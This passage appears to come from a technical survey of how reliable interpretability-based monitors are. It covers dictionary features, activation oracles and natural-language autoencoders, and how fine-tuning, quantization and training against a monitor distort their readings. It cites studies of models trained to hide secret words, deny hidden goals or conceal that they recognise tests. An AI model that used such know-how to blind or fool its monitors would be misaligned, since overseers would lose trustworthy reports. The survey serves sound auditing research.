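| Moves complaints outside the dictionary | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
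| Makes praise use the complaint direction | (5, 0, 0), for praise | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Only moving complaints outside the dictionary causes a large error, and even that error may be too small to notice when averaged over many tokens. If one token in 1,000 carries the complaint vector and the activations have a total variance of 100, the unexplained variance rises by 25/(1,000 × 100), or 0.025 percentage points. If the feature is inactive and there is no error, the model may also have stopped representing complaints, in which case the reading would be correct.

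Splitting can occur without any update. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes it partly to the usual training loss, which can make specialised features take over cases that a broader feature should cover.

### Good reconstruction with different features

In early work on reusing dictionaries, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reported that dictionaries trained on a base model usually work well on its chat version, although they failed on one Gemma model and on rare activations of unusual size. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found much the same and suggested that fine-tuning mostly re-weights existing features. If so, a dictionary can still reconstruct the model's activations well while the meaning of each feature's activation strength changes.

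Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested this on six pairs of base and chat models. Switching from the base model's activations to the chat model's increased the unexplained variance by only 2–3%. They then selected the 13–17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most and compared which features were active. The number of shared features, divided by the number active in either model, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each model has 100 features active at a time, so the two shared only about 18 to 67. The overlap is probably higher on more typical tokens.

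The change affected features relevant to safety. For the base and chat versions of one model, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. The two lists shared only five features. An auditor who chose features on the base model would have missed most of those that respond most strongly to harmful instructions in the chat model, though differences in prompt format may explain some of the mismatch.

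A dictionary's reconstruction can look good even when the model is badly damaged. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B to zero. With one pruning method, the model's perplexity (higher means worse text prediction) rose from 64 to 34,020, but the original dictionary's unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and the number of active features per token hardly changed. With a cruder method, unexplained variance reached 7.7% and the number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

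### How much the strengths change

Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared activations and feature strengths before and after. Training on 2,000 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another caused the largest change. In a late layer, the cosine similarity was 0.960 for the activations but only 0.557 for the strengths. Even at a cosine of 0.96, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the whole activation, which makes the larger change in strengths less surprising. The drop could come from only a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning another model on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features.

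Quantization can also alter strengths. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through the original Gemma-2-2B and through versions with fewer bits per weight, then correlated each feature's strengths across tokens:

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features with correlation above 0.9 | From 0.5 to 0.9 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
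| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Duan emphasises that at 7 bits the model predicted text better while almost a fifth of its features deteriorated. The perplexity figures are weaker evidence than the feature figures, because the original model's perplexity was 459 by this method and 46 by another. Borobia and colleagues measured 410 for the same model and call that figure anomalously high.

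The correlations don't measure calibration, since each would be 1 even if every strength halved. Duan also left out features active on fewer than one token in 1,000, which might include those for rare behaviours that a monitor is meant to catch. The results also can't be compared directly with Duan's other benchmark, which measured AUROC on labelled prompts rather than correlations, so they don't show that features are more fragile than the probes in that benchmark, even though quantization hardly affected those probes.

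### Weak activations are the least reliable

Features with low peak activation degraded most in Duan's experiment. At 6 bits, only 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation kept a correlation above 0.9, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Smith and colleagues say that small activations often don't seem interpretable even in an unchanged model.

Small changes in the input can also change which features are most active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many of a text's most active features remained among the most active after a change, and whether individual features switched on or off. Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66–73%, depending on the model and dictionary. It did not switch off any of the strongest features they tracked, so the features that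 changed were probably weaker ones. Changes chosen to disturb the features had a much larger effect. Probes on the same activations still recognised the text's general subject or tone in nearly all cases, but this isn't a fair test of the probes because the changes did not target them.

The lower part of a calibration map is therefore the least reliable. In the invented example, most messages with any activity are in the weakest group.

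### Refitting the map or the dictionary

If the feature still responds to the property, new labels can be used to refit the mapping from activation strength to probability. If other features now represent the property instead, someone has to find them or train a classifier on the whole dictionary.

Training a new dictionary is more complicated than training a new probe, because the new features may not match the old ones. When Borobia and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same model with different random seeds, fewer than 4% of features had a close match in both directions. The features of a new dictionary therefore need new names and new maps. Du avoids this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) by training one dictionary on activations from the base model and all later checkpoints together. This makes strengths comparable across checkpoints, but the dictionary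 can't be trained until all the checkpoints exist.

### Training against features

No study has measured whether feature strengths stay calibrated after developers train a model against them. The closest study is *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which puts features into the training loss for a model that matches images with text. The loss penalizes the model for adding or dropping features, which is meant to preserve the readings rather than improve a score. After fine-tuning, the feature overlap with the original model was 0.78, and the old dictionary left 25% of the variance unexplained. Feature strengths still changed despite the penalty, with the model giving more weight to features relevant to the new task.

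The equations suggest that training with a penalty on a single feature's strength would push the activation only far enough to turn the feature off, even if the model still represented the property in other directions. This is because, with ReLU, the gradient of a penalty λfᵢ with respect to the activation is λwᵢ while the feature is active and zero once it is inactive.

Suppose this happened to the invented complaint feature and customers sent the same 1,000 messages. All 1,000, including the 84 complaints, would now be in the silent group, so the true frequency of complaints in that group would be 8.4%. The old map would give every message a 4% probability of being a complaint. A new map could correct this to 8.4%, but it would still give every message the same probability.

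## Answers from activation oracles and how far their confidence can be trusted

An auditor can ask an activation oracle about a property without first finding a dictionary feature for it. But the oracle's answer comes with neither a probability nor the activation strength that a feature would provide.

### How an activation reaches the oracle

An oracle is usually a copy of the model it reads, plus a LoRA adapter. The auditor runs the model under study on a prompt and saves its activations v₁ to v_K at one layer. The oracle gets a separate prompt, made up of the layer number, K placeholder tokens and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?". At each placeholder, the software changes the oracle's own activation hₖ to

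h′ₖ = hₖ + s ‖hₖ‖ · vₖ / ‖vₖ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and s, normally 1, sets the strength of the injection. The remaining layers process the changed activations together with the question, and the oracle writes its answer token by token. Karvonen and colleagues add the new vector instead of overwriting hₖ because overwriting made the activations grow excessively during training.

The formula keeps the direction of vₖ and discards its length. If an update doubled every activation without changing its direction, the oracle's input would stay the same, but the weighted sum in a linear probe trained before the update would double. An update that changes the activations' direction can cause errors in both.

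### Five ways to attach a confidence

Torrielli and colleagues compared five methods of estimating an oracle's confidence, using four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each oracle read activations from 20 models, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without writing it. Each method was tested on 6,000 samples per oracle, from 100 prompts to each model and three wordings of the question to the oracle. The secret word never appeared in the text, so a correct answer had to come from the activations. Without them, no method could have been right more than one time in 20.

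The methods work as follows:

- Answer probability: multiply the probabilities that the oracle gave to the tokens of its answer word.
- Agreement: ask the same question 20 times with random sampling, and take the share of the most common answer.
- Self-reported number: ask the oracle, after it has answered, how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Scored labels: ask for one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and use the probability that the oracle gives to "very high", whichever label it would have written.
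- Forced choice: compute the oracle's probability for each of the 20 candidate words, and divide by their total.

The ranges below cover the four oracles. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Method | What the auditor needs | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A list of possible answers | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement, at the default sampling temperature | 20 generations per question | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
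| Answer probability | The oracle's token probabilities | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Scored labels | The oracle's token probabilities | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Self-reported number | One more question | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The self-reported numbers are useless for judging whether an answer is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" practically every time and was right in 21.7% of cases, which gives an ECE of 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. The oracle for the larger Qwen model tended to report higher numbers when it was wrong. In one pair of samples from a model hiding the word "blue", it reported 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer, while agreement gave the correct one 75% and the incorrect one 10%. The oracle therefore produces a usable signal of uncertainty, but the signal is lost when it writes a number. Scored labels recover part of it, because the probability of "very high"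 varies from sample to sample even though it is nearly always the most likely label.

Forced choice also raised the oracles' accuracy, from 22–43% when they wrote freely to 53–65%. At least 98% of the wrong free answers named none of the 20 candidates. They were words like "secret" or "password", or were blank. Suppose an oracle gives a probability of 0.60 to "secret", 0.10 to "moon" and 0.05 to the other 19 candidates together. Writing freely, it would answer "secret". Forced choice excludes "secret", so the oracle answers "moon" with a confidence of 0.10/0.15, or 67%.

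The same division is a weakness when the true answer is missing from the list, because the candidates' probabilities still add up to 1 and a wrong word can receive high confidence. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no reliable list, and Torrielli and colleagues consider this the most important case for auditing. In this case, they suggest using agreement or answer probability to decide which answers to check by hand first. This requires a good ranking but not calibration.

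### Agreement measures repeatability

Agreement estimates how likely the oracle is to repeat its answer. This matches the chance that the answer is right only if the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, happens to suit the oracle. For Gemma-2-9B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.75 reduced the ECE from 0.61 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 22% to 20%. The extra randomness mostly lowered agreement until it matched accuracy.

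Torrielli and colleagues set the temperature to the value at which average agreement equals accuracy on a few labelled secret words. Five words were enough to come close to the best result for each oracle. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across oracles, so a setting tuned for one may not suit another.

An auditor can also use agreement between samples as a filter without treating it as a probability. In a secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. By these figures, the filter discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers.

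On yes-or-no questions, an oracle's logits can rank cases well even when its written answers are inaccurate. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question. On one test of whether a model was being sycophantic, the oracle's written answers had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle has the same problem as a probe with a misplaced threshold, and fitting a new threshold on labelled cases would probably fix much of it.

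### Calibrating on one secret and using the result on another

With labelled samples, the usual calibrators work well on more samples of the same kind. They are less dependable when the secret is new. Torrielli and colleagues fitted Platt scaling in two ways, once on a random half of the samples and once on all the samples for ten of the 20 words, and tested it on the rest:

| Oracle and method | ECE after fitting on random samples | ECE after fitting on other words |
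|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer probability | 0.018 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B, agreement | 0.024 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-8B, forced choice | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, answer probability | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, agreement | 0.027 | 0.012 |

For agreement with the Qwen3-8B oracle, the calibrator did harm. On the ten unseen words, the ECE had been 0.061 before calibration.

The likely reason is that some words are much easier to recover than others. The Qwen3-8B oracle's majority answer was right in 83% of samples for "moon" but 12% for "rock". The Gemma-2-9B oracle never named "wave", while the Gemma-3-27B oracle named it 47% of the time. A score can be well calibrated over all 20 words but overstate the chance of success for some and understate it for others. An auditor looking for one unknown secret can't tell whether the score is too high or too low for that word. The words were also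 split into two groups only once for each oracle, so the larger Qwen model's good result may depend partly on how they were divided.

### An oracle can lose a single word

When a probe becomes outdated, training a new one on the updated model usually fixes the problem. The equivalent fix for an oracle is to retrain it on the updated model's activations, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that this can make the problem worse.

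They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". One oracle learned from the original model's activations, and the others each learned from a model hiding a word. The procedure and the training tasks were the same for all of them. The effect was clearest with models that readily gave hints and whose fine-tuning contained no ordinary conversation:

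| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Exact word recovered | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All three kinds of oracle read the same fine-tuned models. The original oracle recovered the word from their activations 94% of the time, so the word must also have been present in what the other oracles received. The loss must come from how those oracles process the activations.

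Another test used one model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". While the model was giving hints, the oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" less than a fifth of the original oracle's probability, but gave "moon" three-quarters of it. The oracle trained on a moon model gave "moon" less than half the original oracle's probability and "leaf" slightly more than the original did. So the blind spot depends on the oracle's own training, even when both words are present in the same activations.

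Bersia and Gaintseva also used probes on a late layer of the leaf oracle, which could tell which of the five words a model was hiding with 93% accuracy, compared with 94% for probes on the original oracle and 20% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probes read the oracle's activations over the tokens of its own answer. If the oracle wrote "tree" whenever it read a leaf model, a probe could identify the leaf models from that wrong answer.

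Removing parts of the adapter gives firmer evidence. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 of 36, the probability of the hidden word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3, from 0.13 to about 0.37 for the wave oracle. The activations being read had not changed, so the oracle was evidently receiving the information but failing to turn it into the right word. Switching off the fine-tuning in the last six layers had little effect. Switching it off in the first six reduced the probability to almost zero, presumably because the oracle needs those layers to answer at all.

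The experiments don't establish why training has this effect. One plausible explanation is that a model fine-tuned only on the word game carries a trace of its secret word in all its activations, whatever the text is about. The oracle's training questions are about other things, such as system prompts and neighbouring tokens, and the secret word is almost never the correct answer. Training would then reward the oracle for ignoring the trace. A fresh probe avoids this problem because it is trained on labels for the property it has to detect. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't supply such labels to an oracle.

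The finding comes from one base model and five words. Every oracle had more trouble reading models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, and the oracles differed less on those models.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

If an oracle with a blind spot became unsure of itself, an auditor could at least set its answers aside. Bersia and Gaintseva checked this using entropy, which measures how widely the oracle spreads its probability at the point where it names the word:

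H = −Σ q(v) ln q(v),

where q(v) is the probability of token v. An entropy of H corresponds to an even choice among e^H tokens. The averages for the oracles were:

| Activations being read | Original oracle | Trained on the same word | Trained on other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-giving model, asked for a hint | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Hint-giving model, pressed to reveal the word | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
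| Refusing model, asked for a hint | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Refusing model, pressed to reveal the word | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The original oracle recovered less from the refusing models, and its entropy rose, as it should. In the bottom row, its entropy was equivalent to about 300 equally likely tokens, while the retrained oracles were nearly certain, with an entropy equivalent to 1.2 tokens. Entropy was also nearly the same whether an oracle was reading its own word or another word, although accuracy could differ greatly between the two.

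In representative figures for the hint-giving leaf model, the original oracle gave its top token a probability of 0.80 and "leaf" 0.63. The leaf oracle gave its top token 0.86 and "leaf" 0.28. An auditor who used the top token's probability as the confidence score would have seen it rise slightly, even though the probability of the right word, "leaf", fell by more than half.

Agreement would probably fail in the same way, since an oracle that gives one wrong token a probability of 0.86 will repeat it in most of the 20 samples. Forced choice might do better if the wrong token isn't among the candidates. Nobody has measured the ECE of any of the five methods on an oracle with a known blind spot.

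### Whether the model, the oracle or both have changed

An oracle starts out matched to the model whose activations it was trained on, but in most audits the model has since changed and the oracle has not. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains why this happens with a related kind of decoder: an auditor is likely to receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, and training a new decoder for each copy would cost more than the audit.

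Karvonen and colleagues designed their oracles to read fine-tuned models, but trained them only on activations from the original models. All the calibration results of Torrielli and colleagues also come from oracles reading fine-tuned models. These results show that an oracle can give usable probabilities after the model has changed. They don't show how much the change worsened calibration, because the original models had no secret word to ask about. A before-and-after comparison would need questions that have an answer in both models, such as what language the model is processing.

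Two other studies applied an unchanged oracle to a fine-tuned model and scored how well it ranked cases. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a section sign to its answer when it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning testing in its reasoning. They then asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. With the best of 18 ways of reading the oracle's answer, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.632. The best linear probe reached 0.661. The base model without the oracle's adapter reached 0.580 when given the same 18 choices, so the oracle's training added little. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best readout on the same benchmarks. The low score doesn't prove that fine-tuning damaged the reading, since recognition of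 a test may be hard to detect in any model.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) used an oracle to check fine-tuned models that denied having hidden goals. The oracle's score was P(No) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), a forced choice between two answers. The study used AUROC to measure how well this score separated lies from honest answers, so it too tested ranking rather than calibration.

When developers retrain the oracle but not the model, the oracle's old confidence settings may no longer apply. Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions, source texts, layers and injection strength of an oracle for Qwen3-8B. Its score above chance rose from 0.24 to 0.44 on a benchmark whose tasks mostly concern the original model's own reasoning. They note that training an oracle to be more specific also gives it more opportunities to be wrong. The benchmark tests answer quality, and whether a temperature or calibrator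 tuned for the old oracle would suit the new one remains untested.

Both the model and the oracle had changed in the experiments that revealed blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva could attribute the difference to the oracle because they compared oracles on the same fine-tuned model. An auditor who has only a retrained oracle cannot make this comparison. In these experiments, an auditor who kept the original oracle and asked both oracles the same questions would have discovered the blind spot, because the two would often have named different words.

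### Training aimed at the oracle

In all of these secret-word experiments, the training loss depended on the models' text and not on any oracle's answers, so a model could satisfy it by keeping the word out of its text. Any effect on the oracle was therefore a side effect, as with the routine updates that made probes drift. It could even help the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues mention a concern that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces in the activations, which is why they also trained their secret-word models on ordinary chat. The 94% recovery rate of Bersia and Gaintseva's original oracle comes from models trained without ordinary chat, so it may overstate what an oracle would recover from a more ordinary model.

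No published study appears to have measured an oracle's calibration after training or search directed at that oracle. The nearest result is on natural-language autoencoders, where Dingeto found that optimizing an explanation for a high reconstruction score can hide most of the penalty for false claims.

If training rewarded a model whenever an oracle gave a harmless answer, the oracle might start to give that answer consistently, whether or not the model had become harmless. Agreement would then be high even when the answers were wrong. The probe experiments suggest first measuring the oracle's ECE and AUROC before and after training, with a comparison run that leaves out the reward. It would also be useful to ask questions that were not used in the reward, because an oracle that fails on one wording may still answer another correctly.

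## Text explanations scored by reconstruction

Unlike an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder scores every explanation, and its developers train it to maximize that score. But a high score is weak evidence that any single claim in the explanation is true.

### How an explanation gets its score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic make two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h from a middle-to-late layer in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It receives the explanation but not h, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of h, written ĥ.

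The loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ. Because the software first scales activations to length 1, only their direction counts:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Minimising this distance is the same as maximising the cosine. To summarise performance over many activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect.

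Training has two stages. In the first, another language model reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be processing at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This brings the fraction explained to 0.3–0.4. The second stage, reinforcement learning, raises it to 0.6–0.8. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation and learns to favour those with the smallest reconstruction error, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same explanations. A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style. In early runs without the first stage, some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as the fraction explained rose.

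The model being explained stays frozen, so its activations cannot drift or lose information, and a probe would give the same scores before and after the explainer is trained. Training optimizes the explainer, which can change how well its text matches the activation.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false claims

A false claim does not lower the reconstruction score if the reconstructor ignores it, and lowers it very little if the claim affects only a small part of the activation. It can even raise the score if the reconstructor has learned to associate those words with that kind of activation.

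A true and informative claim may also earn nothing. In Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, the lowest possible average loss for an explanation z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer would write z. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The loss is 2 with or without the explanation.

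Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their objective does not require explanations to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They used a language model to check the explanations' claims about the input text and found that a substantial share were false. Broad themes were right more often than details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so reconstruction error is a poor check on single claims.

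Claims about the model's own reasoning can't be checked against a text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading explanations for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. It also reports that on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, explanations showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

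Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that those percentages are not calibrated. They counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled explanations referred to a test. If 1% of explanations did so, independently of one another, 39% of transcripts would count, but with 10 samples only about 10% would. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. The figures are more useful for comparisons. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness stayed the same or fell in all eleven.

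### Checking one claim at a time

Dingeto measured how much the score depends on individual claims, using a verbalizer and reconstructor that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. The study rescales the cosine so that 0 is the average score for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A language model then changed one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative and left the rest alone. The effect of the change is

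Δ = score of the original explanation − score with the claim changed.

Dingeto calls the claim grounded if Δ exceeds a small threshold. This means that the reconstruction depends on the claim, but the claim can still be false.

The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with 0.10. These are lower bounds because the method is not very sensitive. In one control, it detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. If it also detected only 28% of grounded claims, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5% (2.1/0.28). The control used a somewhat different procedure, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that low sensitivity alone doesn't explain why so few claims were found to be grounded.

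The reconstruction score depended mainly on the general subject. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, whereas masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Many details were probably never in the activation. After correction for guessing, probes were about 6% accurate on specific facts and 18% accurate on the general subject. A verbalizer that names a person or a book therefore often has little information to draw on.

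Dingeto then tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose, but the separate audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. This is another example of Goodhart's law, in a measure designed to fix the original score.

### Private codes and the independent reconstructor

Dingeto found a more serious problem in synthetic tests, where the truth of every claim was known. A verbalizer and reconstructor learned to explain the activations of small models trained on template-generated stories, like those in the drift experiments. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror, but still scored 0.94. Changing the false word "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, but changing the true name "Mia" lowered it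 by only 0.01.

The reconstructor had learned to use the false words as signals. Dingeto calls this a private code and found such codes in all five runs with standard training. For the affected details, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. One code used a detail that appeared in the story only after the point where the activation was taken, so the activation could not have contained it.

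To expose the codes, Dingeto rescored the explanations with an independent reconstructor that was trained without any of the pair's output. The overall score was 0.17 to 0.38 lower. For details that carried a code, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor were simply worse, the true claims would also have stopped being grounded.

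### Identification and discrimination

An explanation can identify an activation among many others without showing which of two similar claims about that activation is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) calls these tasks identification and discrimination, and tests both on a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, apparently the one Dingeto audited. Denamganaï runs each candidate text through the reconstructor and measures the cosine similarity between the result and the real activation. This test should be easier than a human reader's task, because a human never sees the activation.

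| Text competing with the original explanation | Comparisons won by the original |
|---|---|
| Explanation of an activation from another conversation | 320 of 320 |
| Same explanation with one claim made false | 60.2% (95% interval 47–73%) |
| Same explanation with one word replaced mechanically | 48–51% |

Guessing would win 50% of the comparisons. In one conversation, the false version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The interval for such changes includes 50%, but the estimate is higher than the results for all six kinds of mechanical replacement, so the score may contain a weak signal about truth.

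The signal is so weak because changing one word in the explanation moves the reconstruction only slightly, and almost at right angles to its existing error. The reconstruction misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and the change moves it by about 1.6 degrees. A move of that size at exactly right angles would raise the error by only 0.055 degrees. Denamganaï measured an average increase of 0.06 degrees for explanations with one false claim, which raises the training loss from 0.1456 to 0.1464.

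Light paraphrases that kept every claim raised the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Someone who used the score to measure confidence would therefore tend to prefer a false claim in the verbalizer's usual words over a true account in new ones.

The 60.2% figure may be too low for true claims, because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanations are true. Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer. If a claim was already false, changing it leaves a choice between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth could only guess. Dingeto's audit avoids this problem because it measures whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

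Denamganaï also looked for private wording by having a model outside the pair rewrite the explanations. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the angle between it and the reconstruction from another conversation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, but this doesn't necessarily indicate a private convention, since word order carries meaning in ordinary English. About 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the angle, although a language-model judge rated their meaning as unchanged.

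This is consistent with Dingeto's synthetic results. On the released pair, Dingeto also found that most of the score survived paraphrasing. The codes developed in small models with a closed vocabulary, where every explanation named a value for every detail, even those missing from the activation. A released verbalizer writes free text about varied subjects, so a code may be less useful.

Paraphrasing can only reveal codes that depend on exact words. If "mirror" stood for a compass, the code might still work after "mirror" was replaced with "looking glass". An independent reconstructor would be a better test. The closest result for released verbalizers comes from Audrey Anurin, whose work Denamganaï summarises. Anurin found that another model's reconstructor could still use a verbalizer's explanations, but with a loss equivalent to 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Codes could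 explain part of that loss, but so could ordinary differences between the models.

### False claims during longer training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing faults into one index, which had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with the fraction of variance explained. Some of this correlation reflects worse writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also seen. But the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the share of text they occupied both rose as well, by up to 11 percentage points.

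The explanations still became more useful during training, in that a separate language model given only the explanation got better at answering questions about the source text as training went on. Even a false detail can be informative. For a text about the real name of the singer Jonn Hart, one explanation offered several wrong names, from which a reader could still infer that the text was giving someone's real name.

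Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward. They gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewarded the verbalizer more if its explanation helped remove the noise. In the example with four directions, "east or west" now earns a reward because it helps the reconstructor tell whether a noisy point came from the east or the north.

| Model | Training | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Accuracy on questions about the source |
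|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released version | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| | Repeated standard training | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| | Noise-removal reward | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released version | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| | Repeated standard training | 77.8% | 84.2% |
| | Noise-removal reward | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Repeated standard training | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| | Noise-removal reward | 72.8% | 78.4% |

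The new reward made explanations more reliable without making them much less useful. Most claims were still unsupported, because this reward doesn't measure truth either. A language model did all the judging and excluded predictions of later text and statements about hidden computation, so the percentages cover only claims about the text already read.

The first stage of training has a lasting effect on how plausible the explanations are. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) first trained one verbalizer on entirely implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as a verbalizer with a normal start (0.68 versus 0.70 of variance explained, according to Denamganaï). In the normal verbalizer, reinforcement learning reduced the share of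 plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

Longer training can also make explanations less useful for particular audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) averaged results over twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B, each with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing a secret word or an injected concept for most of the training, but they got worse at indicating when a book was written and which technique the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. The reconstruction reward was still rising, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the decline.

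Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information that contributes little to reconstruction with information that contributes more. In the extreme case, explanations could copy the source text. They trained one version to read activations from twelve consecutive tokens, and its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The quotations are accurate, but an auditor could read the same text in the transcript.

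Bazzani and Mossing added a short phase of 50 rounds in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was in detecting injected concepts. When they used this kind of reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme, one explanation described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Such statements are seldom wrong but carry less information, much like a readout that gives the base rate for every case.

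### Training the model to keep chosen content readable

Dingeto's proposed remedy changes the model being explained. During its training, small linear classifiers, called heads, learn to predict chosen facts about the text from the activations at one layer. The model minimises

L = L_LM + w · L_heads,

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text and w sets the weight of the heads. The optimization pressure now falls on the model itself, but it favours keeping information readable. The heads learn from facts about the text and not from a score that an explanation can influence.

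In the synthetic tests, new verbalizers trained on such models described the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 0.1%.

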